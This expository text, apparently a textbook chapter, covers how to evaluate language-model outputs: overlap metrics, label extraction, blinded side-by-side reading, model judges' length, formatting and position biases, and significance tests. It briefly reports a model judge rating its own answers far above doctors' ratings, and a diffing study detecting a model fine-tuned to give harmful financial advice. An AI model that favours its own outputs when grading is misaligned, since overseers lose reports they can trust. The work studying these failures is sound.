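A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but passing seven or eight tests doesn't prove that it is right for every input. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could read or maintain the program.

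### Parsing a document and comparing the parts

Most documents can't be run like code, but a program can read the structure of many of them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses this in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, subtitles and recipes. A model edits a document and then, in a separate session, reverses the edit. For example, it splits a ledger into files by type of expense and later merges them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the original serves as the reference and nobody has to write one.

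Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each kind of document to compare the two versions. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. An overlap score would fall by about the same amount for both changes.

They then tested whether general-purpose methods could have done the job without 52 parsers. They took 9,851 restored documents and compared each method's scores with the parsers' scores using Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. They also looked separately at about 4,600 hard cases, in which the restored document was within 20% of the original's length. (Any method can spot an empty or truncated file.)

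| Method | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as model judge | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the hard cases, even the best method accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. ROUGE-L scored documents too low for changes that kept the meaning, while the model judge scored documents too high when they looked right but contained serious errors. BERTScore covered only the first 512 tokens of documents that were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The judge cost about $4 per 1,000 documents, while ROUGE-L and the parsers are free to run.

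ROUGE-L came close to a strong model judge here partly because the correct result is the original document, so a good output should have nearly the same words. The study also treats the parsers as the standard. Laban and colleagues tested the parsers by removing parts of documents and checking that scores fell in proportion, but they acknowledge that a parser misses any error it wasn't written to detect. The correlations measure each method's agreement with the parsers, which may differ from its agreement with an accountant or a cook.

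The test also checks only the end result. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 individual edits, it found that models had attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them. A half-done edit is easier to undo, so the score probably overstates how well models do what users ask.

### When labelling accuracy predicts writing quality

Large gaps usually carry over from labels to text, as they did for the best models in the study by Boag and colleagues, but smaller gaps do so only under certain conditions.

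One condition for scoring the outcome directly is that the labels come from the text being evaluated. A separate labelling test measures how well a model chooses a label when prompted, but the model may not use that ability when it writes. RoBERTa, which predicted verdicts far better than the tuned Llama model in the Indian court study, can't write explanations. In the peer-review study, the model with the most accurate ratings wrote comments that overlapped least with the experts', though that doesn't prove the comments were bad.

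The model must also beat a constant answer by a clear margin, and so must any system that generates the report text. *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation perform no better than unconditioned baselines* illustrates the risk, because those baselines write reports without using the image. If a system can't beat them, its scores reflect what reports usually say, not what is wrong with the patient.

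The labels also have to cover what the reader needs. CheXbert's 14 labels tracked the radiologists' counts of missing findings well but their counts of invented findings poorly. If a doctor only wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia, a summary's quality depends mostly on whether the pneumonia label extracted from it matches the true diagnosis. If the doctor also needs to know which lung is affected, how badly, and whether the pneumonia has worsened since the last scan, testers have to extract and score those facts as well.

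## The view that outputs must be read side by side

Overlap and label scores can show that an output lost points, but not why. In the clinical-notes study, only the printed sample corrections showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on overlap both for harmless explanations and for rewriting the wrong sentence.

In side-by-side reading, a person compares two or more models' outputs to the same input. Its supporters argue that nothing else can explain a ranking reversal. Suppose an X-ray summary gets the right label but shares few words with the reference. The model may have used a synonym, added a sentence of advice, or named the wrong lung, which the label doesn't cover. If a summary has high overlap but the wrong label, the model may have dropped a "no", or the classifier may have misread a correct sentence. These causes need different remedies, but the two scores don't distinguish between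 them.

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) make a general version of the argument in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*. They point out that metrics and average ratings estimate typical performance but don't show how bad the worst outputs are or which mistakes lower the average. They had planned to survey the kinds of errors that text-generation systems make, but gave up because so few papers described any. Of the 71 papers that presented a text-generation system at three conferences in 2010, 2015 and 2020, only 29 mentioned any error in the output, mostly in general terms. Five counted errors by category: none of 16 papers in 2010, one of 20 in 2015 and four of 35 in 2020. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that authors leave out error analysis because it takes up pages and reviewers accept papers without it.

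### A procedure for reading

The steps here mostly follow the same paper's advice on error analysis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues allow picking items by metric score, and step 2 does this with two scores at once, which suits a reversal.

1. Draw some items at random from the test set. These show how common each kind of error is. Leave out items that the developers studied while building the model, because they have probably fixed those.
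2. Draw more items from the cells where the scores conflict. Sort the outputs by high or low overlap and by right or wrong label, then sample from "high overlap, wrong label" and "low overlap, right label".
3. Put both models' outputs next to the input. Hide the models' names and the scores, shuffle which output is on the left, and shuffle the order of the items.
4. Code each output with a fixed list of errors, written before the main reading and tested on a few other outputs. The list needs a rule for ambiguous cases. If a match report gives player A two points, when A scored one and B scored two, the error could be the name or the number. Some researchers settle this with a fixed order, such as name before number.
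5. Have two people code the outputs separately, preferably not the people who built the models. Report how often they agree, then settle the disagreements.
6. Publish a table of how often each error occurred in each model's outputs. Quote examples to show what the categories mean, and choose them by a stated rule, such as the first item in each category.

### Forty invented items

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hospital's test set has 400 X-ray reports. A classifier extracts a pneumonia label from each summary, and by that measure the original model is right 88% of the time and the fine-tuned model 85%. The fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L is much higher. With 0.5 as the dividing line for overlap, its 400 summaries fall into four cells:

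| Fine-tuned model | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 250 | 38 |
| Low overlap | 90 | 22 |

The hospital draws 20 items at random from all 400, 10 from the 38 with high overlap and a wrong label, and 10 from the 90 with low overlap and a right label. Two radiologists read both models' summaries of each item, 80 in all, and give each summary a code for its most serious error. After they settle their disagreements, the counts are:

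| | Random items: original | Random items: tuned | High overlap, wrong label: original | High overlap, wrong label: tuned | Low overlap, right label: original | Low overlap, right label: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a finding | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Invents a finding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong side or severity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Needless extra text | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
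| No error | 15 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In seven of the ten items with high overlap and a wrong label, the fine-tuned model wrote the department's stock sentence, "no evidence of pneumonia", about a patient who had it. This error is dangerous, and ROUGE-L gives it a high score. The other three summaries were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled them. If the same share holds for all 38 such items, the classifier mislabeled about 11 correct summaries, and the fine-tuned model's true accuracy is about 88%, the same as the original's. Ten items are too few to be sure, since the 95% confidence interval for three out of ten runs from 7% to 65%, or from 3 to 25 of the 38 summaries. Some of the original model's 48 wrong labels may also be classifier errors, but nobody has checked them.

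Most of the ten summaries with low overlap and a correct label were fine, just worded differently. Three named the wrong lung or the wrong severity, so a correct label did not guarantee a good summary.

Across the 20 conflict items, the fine-tuned model made 11 errors and the original made 5. The hospital chose those items by the fine-tuned model's scores, and half of them because that model's label was wrong, so these counts don't show that the original is better. Only the random items allow a fair comparison, and on those the fine-tuned model made 6 errors and the original made 5. To combine all the items into one estimate, the hospital would have to weight each cell by its share of the 400.

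For agreement between readers, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose one radiologist found an error in 28 of the 80 summaries and the other in 26, and they agreed on whether there was an error in 70 of the 80, so p_o is 0.875. Then p_e is (28/80 × 26/80) + (52/80 × 54/80), or 0.55, and kappa is 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

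### Two narrow domains where people read the answers

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) studied a French-language system that answers questions about plant descriptions. They fine-tuned Llama models on 16,962 expert-checked question-and-answer pairs and drew 100 answers at random from a test set of 1,697 descriptions. A biodiversity expert rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

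| Expert dimension | Mean rating | Correlation with ROUGE-L | Correlation with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.74 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Completeness | 4.53 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 4.48 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

BLEU's correlation with accuracy was about 0.22. The other two dimensions, fluency and botanical terminology, averaged 4.48 and 4.78, and both correlated even more weakly with the automatic scores.

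The worked examples are more informative than the correlations. One question asks for the color of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets. The reference is "The hairs are white." The model answered that the underside "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs", and the expert gave it 5 for accuracy and completeness. Its ROUGE-L was 0.22 because the longest common subsequence is only two words and the answer is 14 words long. Another question is about the base of the leaves, but the reference also describes the tip. The model answered only the question, so its overlap was lower because of a fault in the reference. A third question asks which organs the description mentions. The model lost a point for completeness because it left out the flower stalk, but it also listed the petals, which are in the description and missing from the reference.

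Nainia and colleagues warn that high-scoring answers may contain serious factual errors, but their printed examples show good answers, two of which scored low. Accuracy averaged 4.74 out of 5, so the sample probably contained few bad answers, and when ratings vary this little, no metric can correlate strongly with them. As the paper acknowledges, only one expert read the answers, so the study can't measure agreement between experts. It also covers only one system, so it can't show whether BLEU would have ranked two systems wrongly.

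The Marathi study does compare models, and its readers disagreed with label scores rather than overlap scores. In *Challenges in Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using LoRA PEFT Tuning*, Khade, Jagdale and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small Gemma models from Google on 52,000 instructions and responses, machine-translated from English into Marathi. They ran three models, before and after tuning, on five standard tests of sentiment, science questions and reasoning. F1 fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons. For the instruction-following version of Gemma 2, it fell on all five tests, including from 0.72 to 0.58 on a test of cause and effect.

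They also read and compared the models' answers to 150 open questions on subjects such as culture, mathematics and politics. The tuned models won more often than the originals, partly because the originals sometimes answered in English.

Both results could be right. The tests check which option a model picks, while the readers looked at written answers, so a model might write better Marathi and reason worse. Khade and colleagues interpret the results this way. But the readers' judgments are weak evidence by the standard of the procedure above, because the paper doesn't include how many people read the answers, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each one. Hiding the models' names might not have been enough, since an answer in English identifies the untuned model. A hospital would have the same problem if its fine-tuned model always wrote in the department's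 house style.

### Tools for comparing outputs

Reading hundreds of pairs in a spreadsheet is tiring, and some recent tools make the outputs easier to view. *NeMo-Inspector* (2025) shows outputs from different models or settings next to each other, with code and formulas properly formatted, and lets readers label them and highlight differences. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) applies practices from literary study to the same task. Readers annotate two responses in adjacent panels and can inspect the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

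Other tools search sets of outputs for patterns before anyone reads them. This helps because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run, so a difference in one pair may be due to chance. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a program that uses data mining to find word patterns that differ systematically between two sets of outputs. *VibeCheck* (2024) uses language models to find qualitative differences, and its developers checked the results against differences that human annotators had found.

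*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline like VibeCheck. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The program groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". A model judge then checks each claim on 500 new prompts to measure how often it applies and, when it does, how often it points to the right model.

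One test case was a small model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The pipeline found that the tuned model gave harmful advice. This difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, but in every one of those cases the tuned model gave the harmful advice. The pipeline also found that the tuned model's answers had become drastically shorter, and a token count confirmed that they averaged 68 tokens, down from 496. A change like that would affect every overlap score in a table.

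In a second case, some of Kempf's co-authors had earlier trained the test model to assume that its user was a woman. The pipeline missed this, as did a rival method that examines a separate model's internal features as that model processes the answers. The assumption almost never showed in the answers, so a human reader would have missed it too. Kempf and colleagues say that people should still check any important finding by hand. Ordinary chat prompts may also miss differences that appear only in a specialist domain, so a hospital would need to run such a tool on its own reports.

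### Chosen examples and persuasive style

The most common objection to reading outputs is that an author can choose which examples to quote. In the invented hospital data, someone who favored the fine-tuned model could quote one of the six correct summaries with low overlap, and an opponent could quote one of the seven that missed a pneumonia. Counting errors on randomly drawn items guards against this, provided that the author sets the list of errors and the sample before reading.

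Counting readers' judgments doesn't help if the readers are easily impressed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on people's conversations with ChatGPT to see whether the models would gain its abilities. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

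On standard tests of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, however, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions of which ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 20% |
| Tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
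| Tuned on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The imitation models had learned the form of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer rose from 19.5 to 42.5, compared with 49.2 between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. In one example, an imitation model explains a machine-learning method with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its content is completely wrong.

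Gudibande and colleagues used raters who were not experts, and they recommend domain experts and harder prompts. They hid the model names and shuffled the order of the outputs, but these precautions do not stop a confident tone from swaying raters. Step 4 of the procedure probably helps more, because looking for a missed finding or a wrong side requires the reader to check the claims.

Presentation may influence experts' ratings too. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 doctors, each working in their own specialty, compared four AI systems' answers to real questions from other doctors. The researchers hid the systems' names and gave all answers the same layout. They calculated each system's win difference, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter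 answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23% in those comparisons and +2% when its answer was longer. The longer answers may have been more accurate or may only have looked more thorough, and the ratings can't show which.

### When experts disagree

Two experts who read the same pair of outputs often reach different verdicts. The *EuroExec* experts agreed only loosely on how to rank business answers, and the doctors in Feng and colleagues' study did no better. When two doctors rated the same pair on a five-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other about three quarters of the time. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on accuracy, usefulness, sources and completeness, but only 0.09, close to chance, on which answer was easier to verify.

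Averages can still be stable when individual verdicts aren't. In the main analysis, which covered only comparisons of answers shown without citations, a specialised clinical tool called OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25% for accuracy (confidence interval 18% to 31%). Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21%. Although the researchers had no affiliation with the company behind OpenEvidence, the company supplied the questions from its own users, sent out the survey and paid the doctors, which is a weakness that a large sample doesn't fix. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

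Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts used a checklist to mark whether each point was present in answers to 101 professional tasks, and their kappa was 0.59. The tasks differ from the doctors', so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that raters agree more on "did the summary name the right lung?" than on "which summary is better?"

Feng and colleagues instead favor head-to-head comparison. They cite research that found checklists less accurate in expert fields, because whoever writes a checklist has to decide beforehand what makes an answer good. The hospital could collect both error codes and overall preferences from the same reading. It needs the codes to explain the reversal, and the preferences could show that the code list leaves out something the radiologists care about.

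### Model judges as scaled-up reading

Expert reading is slow, so many teams use a model judge instead, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. In pairwise judging, a program builds a prompt from the input, the two outputs labelled A and B, and the criteria, and the judge returns A, B or a tie. The program then repeats the comparison with the outputs swapped. Under a common rule, an output wins the item only if the judge picks it in both positions, and any other result is a tie. Each model's win rate is calculated from its wins over the test set.

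Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts. The judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is about a third, so 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out the items that people called a tie, whereas a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all three verdicts.

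*MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, cites the original MT-Bench paper's finding that people agree with each other 63% of the time when ties are counted and 81% when they are not. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on such material therefore agrees with them about as often as another person would. A team that publishes an agreement figure should say whether it counts ties.

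The results vary more on specialist material. In *PRBench*, two of three judges agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge matched individual experts' verdicts on research reports 68% of the time, compared with 58% between experts, but the test had only 10 pairs of reports. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) asked for translations suited to a particular audience, such as a sarcastic message to a friend. The judge's ratings of translation quality correlated at 0.73 to 0.87 with those of native speakers in five languages. COMET reached 0.27 to 0.62, and ChrF++, a version of ChrF, did slightly worse in most of the languages. The judge was less reliable on whether the tone suited the audience, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.82.

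The clinical comparison is the least encouraging. Feng and colleagues had three of the competing models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The judges usually agreed with the doctors on the best system but not on the order of the others. Kendall's tau with the doctors' ranking, averaged over the five criteria, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers much higher than the doctors did. Combining the judges into a jury gave −0.07. With only four systems, one swapped pair changes tau by 0.33, so the differences between the judges are less certain than they look. Feng and colleagues also set the judges to do minimal reasoning before answering.

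A judge's performance on one kind of material is a poor guide to its performance on another. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose items have objectively right answers. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 20th of the 21 judges, after ranking fifth on MT-Bench.

### Biases for length, formatting and position

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured judges' biases with pairs of answers built to be equally good, so that a fair judge would call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In others, the content was identical but one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. All five judges are older models.

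| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting affected every judge more than length did, except Llama 3.3 70B, where length had a slightly larger effect. Formatting might make text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This matters for a fine-tuned model because training on plain clinical prose would probably remove the headings and bullets that a general chat model adds. A team can avoid the problem by stripping formatting from all outputs before judging.

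Studies differ on whether judges favour longer outputs. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. That share fell to 57% when the researchers held summaries to 10% of the article's length, which cut the average gap between winner and loser from about 13 words to one. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict on MT-Bench, but they used real answers of different quality and a single prompt. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and a team would need to test for the bias on its own task.

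A length bias in the judge can reverse a ranking even when the models do not differ in quality. Extra words lower ROUGE precision but, with several of these judges, raise the chance of winning. A terse fine-tuned model will then tend to beat a wordy general model on overlap and lose to it under the judge. Length might explain part of the reversal between Claude and the fine-tuned 70B model in the electrocardiography study, although the cardiologist and the model judge both rated Claude better.

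Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an output because it comes first or second. When the answers were identical and judges could declare a tie, Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries of similar length and content, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, so moving the article to the other end of the prompt could change which position the judge favored. Adding an "equal" option and telling judges to assess each criterion before deciding cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

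Position bias also varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. In 908 comparisons of summaries where Haiku's verdict depended on the order, it picked the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. If a team always puts its new model's output second, a judge like that will favor the new model regardless of quality. Judging each pair in both orders turns these false wins into ties.

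Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but had the worst position bias of all 21 judges.

Better prompts reduce some of these faults. Soumik combined swapped answer orders, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even then, the best judge agreed with people 71% of the time. Other faults are ones the judge shares with human readers. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it rated the imitation models nearly as highly as the crowd workers had.

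A team therefore needs human verdicts from its own domain to test a judge against. In the invented hospital, two radiologists have already coded 80 summaries. The hospital could give a judge the same summaries and error list, then compare the judge's kappa with each radiologist against the 0.72 that the radiologists reached with each other.

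## Whether a ranking reversal is real or an artefact

Reading outputs side by side is slow, so it makes sense to check first that the reversal is real. In a reversal, one model is better on accuracy and the other is better on overlap. Either difference could come from chance, if the test set is small, or from a fault in the scoring code.

### Chance differences in accuracy

Suppose the hospital tests its two models on 200 reports. The original model labels 164 correctly (82%) and the fine-tuned model 156 (78%), but the fine-tuned model has the higher ROUGE-L. The standard error measures how much these percentages would typically vary between samples of 200 reports. For a share p of n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.7 points for the original model and 2.9 for the fine-tuned one. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.7² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points.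 The 4-point gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

The results aren't independent, though, because both models labelled the same reports. McNemar's test takes this into account by counting how often each model was right when the other was wrong:

| | Fine-tuned right | Fine-tuned wrong |
|---|---|---|
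| Original right | 146 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 26 |

The 172 reports on which the models were both right or both wrong don't favour either one. If the models were equally good, the other 28 would split about 14 to 14. With b and c for the two counts of disagreement, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-10)^2}{28} = 2.29$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, the chance that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few disagreements, gives 0.18. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

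The number of disagreements matters as much as the percentages. If only the original model had been right on 9 reports and only the fine-tuned model on 1, the accuracies could still be 82% and 78%, but χ² would be 6.4 and p about 0.01. With the disagreements in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the original model's lead runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the test doesn't show that the models are equal either. If the same rates held, the hospital would need about 680 reports for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

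The same test weakens the evidence for one of the reversals in the clinical-notes study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 649 of the 925 notes correctly and o1-preview 624. The counts of caught errors and false alarms imply that o1-preview caught at least 155 errors that Claude missed, and that Claude passed at least 180 error-free notes that o1-preview flagged. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 335 notes, so McNemar's statistic is at most 25²/335, or 1.87, and p is at least 0.17. Claude's lead over o1-preview in accuracy could easily be chance. Its 12-point lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a higher correction score, is more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the accuracy half of that reversal.

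Comparing many models also raises the risk of false positives. Seven systems make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 0.05 level would produce about one "significant" difference on average.

### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs items that are right or wrong. For BLEU and ROUGE, the usual method is the paired bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets by resampling the existing one:

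1. Score every output once and store the parts. For ROUGE, this is each item's score. For BLEU, it is each item's matching and total n-gram counts and the two text lengths.
2. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate both models' scores on exactly those items. For ROUGE, average the item scores. For BLEU, add up the counts first and then apply the formula.
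4. Record the difference between the models.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

A paired bootstrap draws the same items for both models. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does.

The same resamples can test the reversal itself. In each one, the hospital calculates accuracy as well as ROUGE-L and notes whether the two measures still disagree about the better model. In the example, the original model would stay ahead on accuracy in about 92% of resamples. Even if the fine-tuned model led on ROUGE-L every time, the reversal would appear in only 92% of them, short of the 97.5% that corresponds to the usual threshold. With more than two models, the number to record is a model's rank on accuracy minus its rank on ROUGE-L. If the interval for that number includes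 0, the data don't show that the two measures place the model differently. (The shared ranks in the electrocardiography study come from a bootstrap of this kind.)

Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found bootstrapping or significance testing in only 6% of them.

The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test items. The result could also change with another training run, another set of sampled outputs or different references. *References Matter* (2025) shows that, for summaries, swapping one human-written reference for another changes the scores and can change the ranking of the models. A hospital with sentences from two radiologists for each case can check this by scoring the models against each radiologist's sentences separately.

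### A fine-tuned Llama on clinical dialogue

In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) report what looks like a clear reversal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 doctor-patient conversations that ChatGPT had written using a database of diseases. They compared the overlap scores of the tuned and original models on 84 dialogues, and had GPT-4 grade both models' answers to 20 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling it which model wrote each answer.

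| | Original | Fine-tuned | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap, 84 dialogues** | | | |
| BLEU | 0.0033 | 0.0216 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| **GPT-4's grades, 20 questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

Sun and colleagues describe this as a profound disagreement between the two kinds of evaluation, but they also report that none of the differences in GPT-4's grades is statistically significant, which undercuts that description. The gap in accuracy is 0.15 points on average across 20 answers, or 3 points in total. If its p-value comes from an ordinary t-test, the standard error is about 0.37, and the data are consistent with the tuned model being anywhere from 0.6 points better to 0.9 points worse. Detecting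 a true gap of 0.15 with grades this variable would take roughly 950 answers per model, or fewer with a paired test.

GPT-4 graded the original model higher on all four criteria, but these results aren't independent, because the same judge graded the same 20 answers each time and one bad answer can lower all four grades.

The overlap gains are better supported, though the advertised 549% rise in BLEU is so large mostly because the starting score was close to zero. BLEU went from 0.3 to 2.2 on a 100-point scale. Part of the gain may also come from how the original model was set up, since its sample answers include invented lines from the patient and passages that break off mid-sentence. Sun and colleagues removed truncated and empty outputs before scoring, but they don't say how many came from each model. If one model produced more of them, removing them would make that model look better than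 it is.

The study shows that the tuned model's wording moved closer to the references, but GPT-4's comparison on 20 questions did not settle which model was better. Sun and colleagues' recommendation that doctors evaluate such models is still reasonable, because neither measure establishes whether the advice was medically sound.

### Scores on very short answers

A larger test set doesn't help if the scoring code mishandles the outputs. In narrow tasks, the most common problem is short answers. A one-word answer contains no bigrams for ROUGE-2 to count, and a three-word answer contains no 4-grams for BLEU-4.

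In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that widely used code gives a ROUGE-2 score of 0 when either the answer or the reference has fewer than two tokens, and a BLEU score of 0 when either has fewer than four. The answer "pneumonia" therefore scores 0 on both metrics even when the reference is also "pneumonia". Most references in the question-answering sets they examined had only one or two words.

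Ielanskyi and colleagues studied methods for estimating how unsure a language model is. Researchers test such methods by checking whether the uncertain answers turn out to be wrong, and many count an answer as wrong if its overlap score is below 0.5. The choice of score changed the ranking of the methods. Picking the most favourable score for each method could raise one method's share of top-three finishes from 12.5% to 50%. A team exploits the same weakness when it tries several metrics and publishes the one on which its fine-tuned model does best.

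Short answers caused trouble in *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) too, a study of a system that lets a model view a table as text or as an image while answering questions about it. Kwok and colleagues found that ROUGE-L followed accuracy fairly well and BLEU much less consistently, which they attribute to BLEU's demand for exact n-grams when the right answer is short. These are their results on about 200 questions from one benchmark, MMTU, with the full system:

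| | Accuracy | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 0.333 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.8% | 0.316 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 0.355 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.3% | 0.206 | 0 |

BLEU was 0 for every model and setting on this benchmark, so it can't rank the models. ROUGE-L is unreliable here too. Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest ROUGE-L but about half the accuracy of the GPT models, and that accuracy gap is far too large to be chance. Kwok and colleagues mention paraphrases, abbreviations and formatting differences as general causes of such mismatches, but they don't analyse this case.

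ROUGE can also fail when the answer is a label. In a test of whether online posts are hateful, the reference for one post might be "not hateful". The wrong answer "hateful" shares one token with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 2/3. The right answer "this is not hateful" shares both tokens but is four tokens long, so its F1 is also 2/3.

Scoring by word overlap can reverse a ranking. Suppose 90 of 100 posts are labelled "not hateful" and the other 10 "hateful". A model that always answers "hateful" is right 10% of the time and averages 0.70 on ROUGE-1 F1. A model that is always right, but begins each answer with "this is", averages 0.65.

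Benchmarks that mix many tasks often use one overlap score for all of them. Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection of more than 1,600 tasks, reports ROUGE-L for classification tasks as well as writing tasks. On the classification tasks, the ranking of models by ROUGE-L agreed well with the ranking by accuracy, so using an overlap score doesn't always change the order. But a team whose task has a fixed list of labels can calculate accuracy directly, so it has no reason to risk a misleading ranking.

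### Label parsing and truncated outputs

Accuracy can also be wrong if the program that extracts the label from the model's reply makes an error. The three replies below are all correct, and each column shows the result of applying a simple parsing rule to them.

| Reply | Reply must equal a label | Search for "hateful" | Search for "not hateful", then "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | not hateful | hateful | not hateful |
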